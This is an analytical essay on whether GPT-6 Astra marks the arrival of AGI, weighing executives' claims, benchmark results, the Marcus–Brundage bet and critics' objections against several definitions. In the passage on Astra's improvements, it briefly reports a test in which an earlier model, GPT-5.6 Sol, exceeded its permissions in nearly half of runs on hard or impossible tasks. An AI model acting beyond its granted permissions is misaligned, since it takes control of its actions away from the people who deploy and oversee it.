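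Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." This is true, but an arbitrary standard can still be precise enough to use. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, yet drivers know whether they are breaking it. There may, however, be nothing special about the moment a system reaches human level.

A harder problem is that people and machines combine abilities differently. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. A list of human abilities may therefore divide a machine's abilities in the wrong places. The wide range of work that leading models did in 2026 shows that one system can be good at very different things, but not that human categories are the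 best way to describe that system.

Both sides complain that the criteria for human-level AI keep changing. Sceptics can raise the standard to avoid admitting progress, and companies can lower it to announce a success. Musser describes how the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, first for chess, then for Go and chatbots, so that machines never crossed it. The leading laboratories are now trying to remove that boundary.

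Changing the criteria for human-level AI can be honest. People once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was the right response. The change would have been less defensible if Deep Blue had also been able to write essays and diagnose diseases. Someone who rejects a test that a system has just passed should be able to name an ability that people expected the test to measure and that the system lacks, and describe another test for it.

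Van Rooij and colleagues expect the cycle of impressive claims and later debunking to continue, because they think every current system is a decoy. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This is sensible advice about testing, but as a rule for interpreting results it makes their view impossible to refute, because any success would only show that the test was too easy. ARC-AGI-3 was fairer because its designers said in advance what a full score would not prove, so they didn't need to change their criteria when a model got one.

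### Irving's comparison with a long drive

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the destination of a long drive. Even a vague destination gives a clear direction from far away, but once people get close, they can disagree about whether they have arrived.

Suppose someone is driving from Edinburgh to London. "London" could mean the small historic City, the much larger area governed by the Mayor of London, or everything inside the motorway that circles it. In Edinburgh the difference doesn't matter, because all three are hundreds of miles south. At the motorway, one passenger can say they have arrived while another expects an hour more in traffic, even though both know where the car is.

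A term can be meaningful without a sharp definition, as "AGI" was in 2016. Researchers who disagreed about AGI could still agree that no existing system was close to it and that broader, more flexible systems would be progress. The same vague term is much less useful for classifying GPT-6 Astra, which meets some definitions and not others. Classifying a system this close to AGI requires a named definition that specifies a list of tasks, a group of people for comparison and a pass mark.

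The comparison assumes that the possible destinations are close together relative to the length of the journey, and for AGI they may not be. The AI Impacts forecasts for every task and for every occupation were about 70 years apart. Definitions that include physical work could also remain unmet long after a system meets the ones based on mental tasks. If the definitions are that far apart, people working toward AGI may be pursuing different goals.

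An argument that human-level AI will arrive also does not show that it will arrive soon. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn and create", and he expected the range of problems they could handle to match that of the human mind within a "visible future". The program he was describing could prove theorems and solve puzzles, but it was far below human level under any definition in use today.

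## Judging a claim that human-level AI has arrived

Simon expected machines to match the range of the human mind at some point in the future. In September 2026, two leaders of the AI industry said that human-level AI was already here. Five questions help to judge a claim like that:

1. Which definition of AGI is the speaker using?
2. Which people does the system have to match, and with what tools?
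3. Which exact system is the claim about, and did that system produce the results?
4. What evidence is there, and does it measure what the definition requires?
5. What does the definition require that nobody has tested?

Companies usually answer the fourth question best in their announcements, because they publish the results they are proud of. The fifth takes more work, since the reader has to go back to the definition and look for gaps.

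### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman ended that day's press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) used as a headline. Brockman also told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to "this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was more direct in an interview quoted by AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

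In the same interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls AGI "almost this blurry thing". He says OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but that this hasn't happened. Huxiu reports that when a reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

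Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." In the same post he congratulated OpenAI on Astra, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, and promised 400,000 more (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

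Huang had already announced in March that AGI had arrived, around the time of an appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast that Fortune (2026) covered. He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence, according to TechSpot. But he conceded that the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia were zero, according to R&D World.

The first five answers for each September claim are short:

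| Question | Brockman | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None given | None given |
| People to match | None given | None given |
| Exact system | Perhaps GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Evidence offered | Benchmark scores and skill at using a computer | A timeline of OpenAI's models and the number of chips |
| Missing tests | None named | None named |

Journalists supplied their own definitions. Franzen connected the launch to the charter's phrase about economically valuable work, while The Next Web wrote that Brockman was using a different OpenAI definition, "systems generally smarter than humans". A model could meet either definition without meeting the other.

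The two claims also differ in when they can be tested. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads "the AGI era" as a claim about how people will later see this period, much as the first smartphone began an era without having every feature of today's phones. Nobody can test that now. Huang's claim is about the present, so people can test it once someone defines its terms.

Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells the chips that Huang was promoting. Because of this financial interest, his opinion can't replace the missing evidence, though the claim could still be true. The number of chips can't replace that evidence either, because it reflects the cost of training rather than what the model can do.

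OpenAI's other leaders gave different answers. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman had told *Time* about a week earlier that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company at 80 percent of the way to AGI. Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age.

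Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't, because people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing about any system, however capable. Huxiu treats the disagreement as proof, reasoning that the argument would be over if AGI had arrived.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra against tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. It observed that no test is generally accepted, so it examined what evidence existed for Astra on many of them.

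Astra had results on these recent benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

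None of these percentages is a percentage of human ability. A score of 72.6 percent on a set of computer tasks could be above or below what an office worker would get. Of the results the society quotes, only the ARC-AGI-3 result comes with a human comparison.

The society found evidence only from earlier GPT models for two older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra would probably do at least as well as its predecessors in conversation, but that is an inference. One reader commented under Marcus's article on the launch that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. If so, a newer model doesn't necessarily match an older one on every test.

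The society also notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The physical tests are the clearest examples, since OpenAI sells Astra as software. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen, and in the robot student test, it has to take university courses and get a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of paid jobs that a machine could do acceptably. This test doesn't always require a body, but it requires far more evidence than a few benchmarks can provide.

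### Whose proof was it?

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check. The solution therefore does not support what Brockman and Huang had said about Astra in the way many readers will have assumed.

Astra therefore deserves credit for the difficult work of formalisation, but not for the idea. The proof could be evidence that OpenAI has human-level AI somewhere, but not that the model customers can buy is human-level.

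The same rule also excludes some evidence against Astra. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. The article appeared a week after Astra's release, so nearly all of those four months came before the release. The shop's problems are a good reason to test how Astra would run a business, but they don't show how well it would do.

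### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The most concrete test in the September argument came from a bet between Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. On 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and wrote that success at eight would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI.

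| Task | Roughly whose level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters | An ordinary adult |
| Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies | An ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | An ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | An ordinary adult |
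| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | An expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | An expert |
| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help | The very best people |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, with little or no human help | The very best people |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | The very best people |
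| Turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check | The very best people |

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These ten-to-one odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91 percent chance of succeeding, and both men attribute the odds to his strong confidence.

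The rules deal with several problems that other definitions leave open. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task, since people also study before they write a screenplay. A panel chosen by mutual agreement decides whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks, so a task can count even if no company has bothered to do it. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robotics.

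On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks, and that he would like to see Astra try. *2025 in AI predictions* records his earlier forecast that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025.

"None" was already a strict reading by September, and the autumn's results have made some of the tasks look much closer. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for the last task, but a later clarification of the rules requires a system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. One proof that OpenAI chose doesn't establish that. The AI that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is a serious candidate for the discovery task. The judges would have to decide whether the result is worthy of a Nobel Prize, although there isn't one for computer science, and whether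 such a system could also do the other tasks.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with many others. It requires only that an AI match a well-educated adult, yet in September he pointed to the ten tasks instead.

The charge that Marcus moved the goalposts is unfair, because the bet predates *A Definition of AGI* by ten months and Astra by twenty. But Forrester is right about the difficulty. Only six of the tasks are at the level of an ordinary adult or an expert, so a system needs at least two from the hardest group to reach eight, which hardly anyone alive could do. Completing eight tasks would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but a system that completes fewer could still be AGI.

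Reporting the first six separately would be more useful. If a system writes brilliant physics papers but can't follow the plot of a film, that gap counts against any claim that it matches people. Never having written a prize-winning novel doesn't count against a system that does all six in the same way, because most novelists haven't written one either.

### The case for arrival

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, *Nature* published the fullest argument that human-level AI exists, a comment titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, wrote it.

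Chen and colleagues argue that people hold machines to standards that no person meets. General intelligence, they say, doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, and a mind very unlike ours could still have it. We conclude that other people are intelligent from what they say and do across many subjects, and Chen and colleagues think the same reasoning now applies to language models. Their evidence includes a test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, and medal-level results in the mathematics olympiad.

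They then answer common objections, including these:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models only repeat their training data | They solve new problems whose answers were not in the data |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated through text and synthetic speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it |
| They act only when asked | Something that only answers questions could still be highly intelligent |
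| They need far more data than a child | What someone can do matters more than how long they took to learn it |
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too |

The reply about Hawking succeeds against the claim that intelligence requires a body, but not against a definition such as OpenAI's, if that definition covers manual work. The reply about making things up is weaker, because a person with false memories usually still knows whether they have read a particular court case, and because whether anyone can rely on the work depends on how often such errors occur.

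The reply about learning addresses Bach's complaint that training is wasteful, but not the separate complaint that a model stops learning when training ends. Brockman offered an answer to the second when he told Stratechery that he considers it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad" of notes, provided that it learns from its users and adapts to them. He was surprised by how far notes alone had taken OpenAI's models. His observation is consistent with the experiments in which agents with frozen weights got better at a job.

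Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence. Astra also seems better at knowing when to ask for help, one of the abilities that Levels of AGI requires. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into.

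OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related improvement. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48 percent of the time when run without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, found that Astra could work on one job for several days. It built a website with a walk-through model of the Library of Alexandria, which combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling.

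These examples count against the view that Astra is only good at exams. Todd had said that earlier models were worse than almost everyone at navigating websites and at projects lasting more than a couple of days. But Huxiu points out that almost all the favourable examples come from OpenAI or from people it gave early access, and that OpenAI shortened one demonstration from 2 minutes 54 seconds to 15 seconds, so a rating needs results from people who chose the tasks themselves.

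### What the critics say is missing

People reject the claim for different reasons. The table lists the ability that each thinks current AI lacks, or that AGI would need, and a way to look for it.

| Critic | Missing ability | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Simple things that an eight-year-old can do | Search for mental tasks that children pass and Astra fails |
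| Gary Marcus | Robustness in open-ended work | Give it real jobs whose results no program can check |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Consistency across the full range of human abilities | Repeat easy questions in many forms and subjects |
| Demis Hassabis | Invention | Train a model on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it finds general relativity |
| Mike Knoop, ARC Prize | Inventing new concepts and lines of research | ARC-AGI-4, due in 2027 |
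| Ben Goertzel | A creative spark | Have experts compare its original work with people's, without knowing which is which |
| Joscha Bach | Learning well from little data | Train it on far less text |

Walsh's objection is the easiest to check. He told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find a task that a child can do and Astra can't. Such a task would show a real gap in Astra's abilities, provided that it isn't physical and the child does it without help Astra lacks. But if the definition of human-level AI requires success at only most tasks, one failure wouldn't disqualify Astra, and the number and importance of its failures would matter.

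In a reply quoted by Forrester, Marcus also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". That was accurate on the facts available on 6 September.

Hassabis asks for consistency at easy tasks, which most people can manage, and the ability to invent general relativity, which almost nobody has. The world had many excellent physicists in 1910, and Einstein took five more years to complete the theory. A system that failed the 1910 test would be no worse than the other physicists, so the test is useful for judging claims of what Legg calls "full AGI", which includes rare human achievements. It is of little use for judging claims of "minimal AGI", which requires only an ordinary person's abilities.

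Inconsistency is the more damaging objection to the September claims. Employers can do without genius, but they need a bookkeeper who gets the easy entries right. Companies also rarely mention consistency in launch announcements.

Musser reports that Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. For the tasks he gave it, that amounts to saying that Astra matched a leading AI researcher. His comment would count against the claim that AGI has arrived only if he can do other mental tasks that Astra can't, and he gives creative work as an example.

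Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects on different grounds. She told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support the judgement. She asks which humans the phrase "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at what tasks, and with what tools. Those are the right questions, but they support a more modest conclusion than hers, because if nobody can measure AGI, nobody can show that Astra falls short of it. Her objection also doesn't apply to a definition that specifies a task list and a pass mark.

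### A verdict on GPT-6 Astra

These verdicts apply to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI sells it, with its usual tools and memory.

| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989: general AI, main entry | Met | It does a broad range of tasks well enough for people to rely on it at work |
| ISO/IEC 22989: stronger sense in Note 2 | Not met | "All tasks" includes physical ones, and Astra has no body |
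| OpenAI's charter | Untested | Nobody has compared it with people across most paid work |
| Levels of AGI: Competent AGI | Untested | It has no percentiles among skilled adults on a fixed list of tasks |
| Ten-ability score: 100 percent | Untested | The published scores stop at GPT-5, with 57 percent |
| Marcus–Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Untested | Marcus was still asking for an attempt at the launch |

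The claim that Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI is untested, but the evidence leans against it. EconoTimes noted on 28 October that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work, which is a strange omission for a company that defines AGI in terms of work. In Hong's trial, even a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research group's tasks are a small sample of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most paid work should have managed them.

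Whether Astra qualifies as Competent AGI is harder to judge. It might well match the median skilled adult on a simple majority of mental tasks, because much of the list is writing, coding, mathematics and research. If the pass mark were 90 percent of the tasks, it probably wouldn't qualify. Legg, who helped write the scale, called it premature to declare AGI.

The ten-ability score depends on whether the grader accepts saved notes as memory. A grader who follows Hendrycks and colleagues strictly would give Astra zero for storing long-term memories. Its total could then be at most 90 percent, so the verdict would change to "not met" without further testing. A grader who accepts notes would have to test all ten abilities.

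The one clear "met" doesn't establish Huang's claim, because earlier models also did a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. AGI in the sense of ISO/IEC's main entry had therefore arrived well before September. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig date it to 2023 or earlier, and Chen and colleagues made their case without Astra. A claim that AGI arrived *with* Astra needs a definition that Astra meets and its predecessors don't. The ARC Prize Foundation's definition, learning any skill as efficiently as people do, is the most promising, because no earlier model came close to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. But that test covers one kind of skill, and Knoop said at the launch that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet.

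### What has changed by December

The models have improved since these claims. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both results strengthen the case that AI can match or exceed people at hard, well-defined problems, which most critics had already accepted. They are less relevant to the current disagreement, which is about consistency, open-ended work and lasting learning.

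Altman has given the end of this month as the date for an internal system that he would call AGI. But judging an announcement would require answers to the same five questions as judging Brockman's, and outsiders could not test the system if OpenAI kept it internal.

OpenAI's leaders have meanwhile turned to superintelligence and have proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. This shift could leave the September claims without a proper test, because companies have more reason to measure the next model than to go back and test Astra.

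Outsiders could fill part of the gap with fairly little work. A university group with ordinary access to Astra could publish a ten-ability score. To test Astra on the first six Marcus–Brundage tasks, the group would need a new film, a new novel, an unfamiliar game, and some editors, lawyers and programmers to judge the results. Testing Astra against the charter would take far more work, since someone would have to choose a fair sample of occupations and pay experienced people to do the same jobs.
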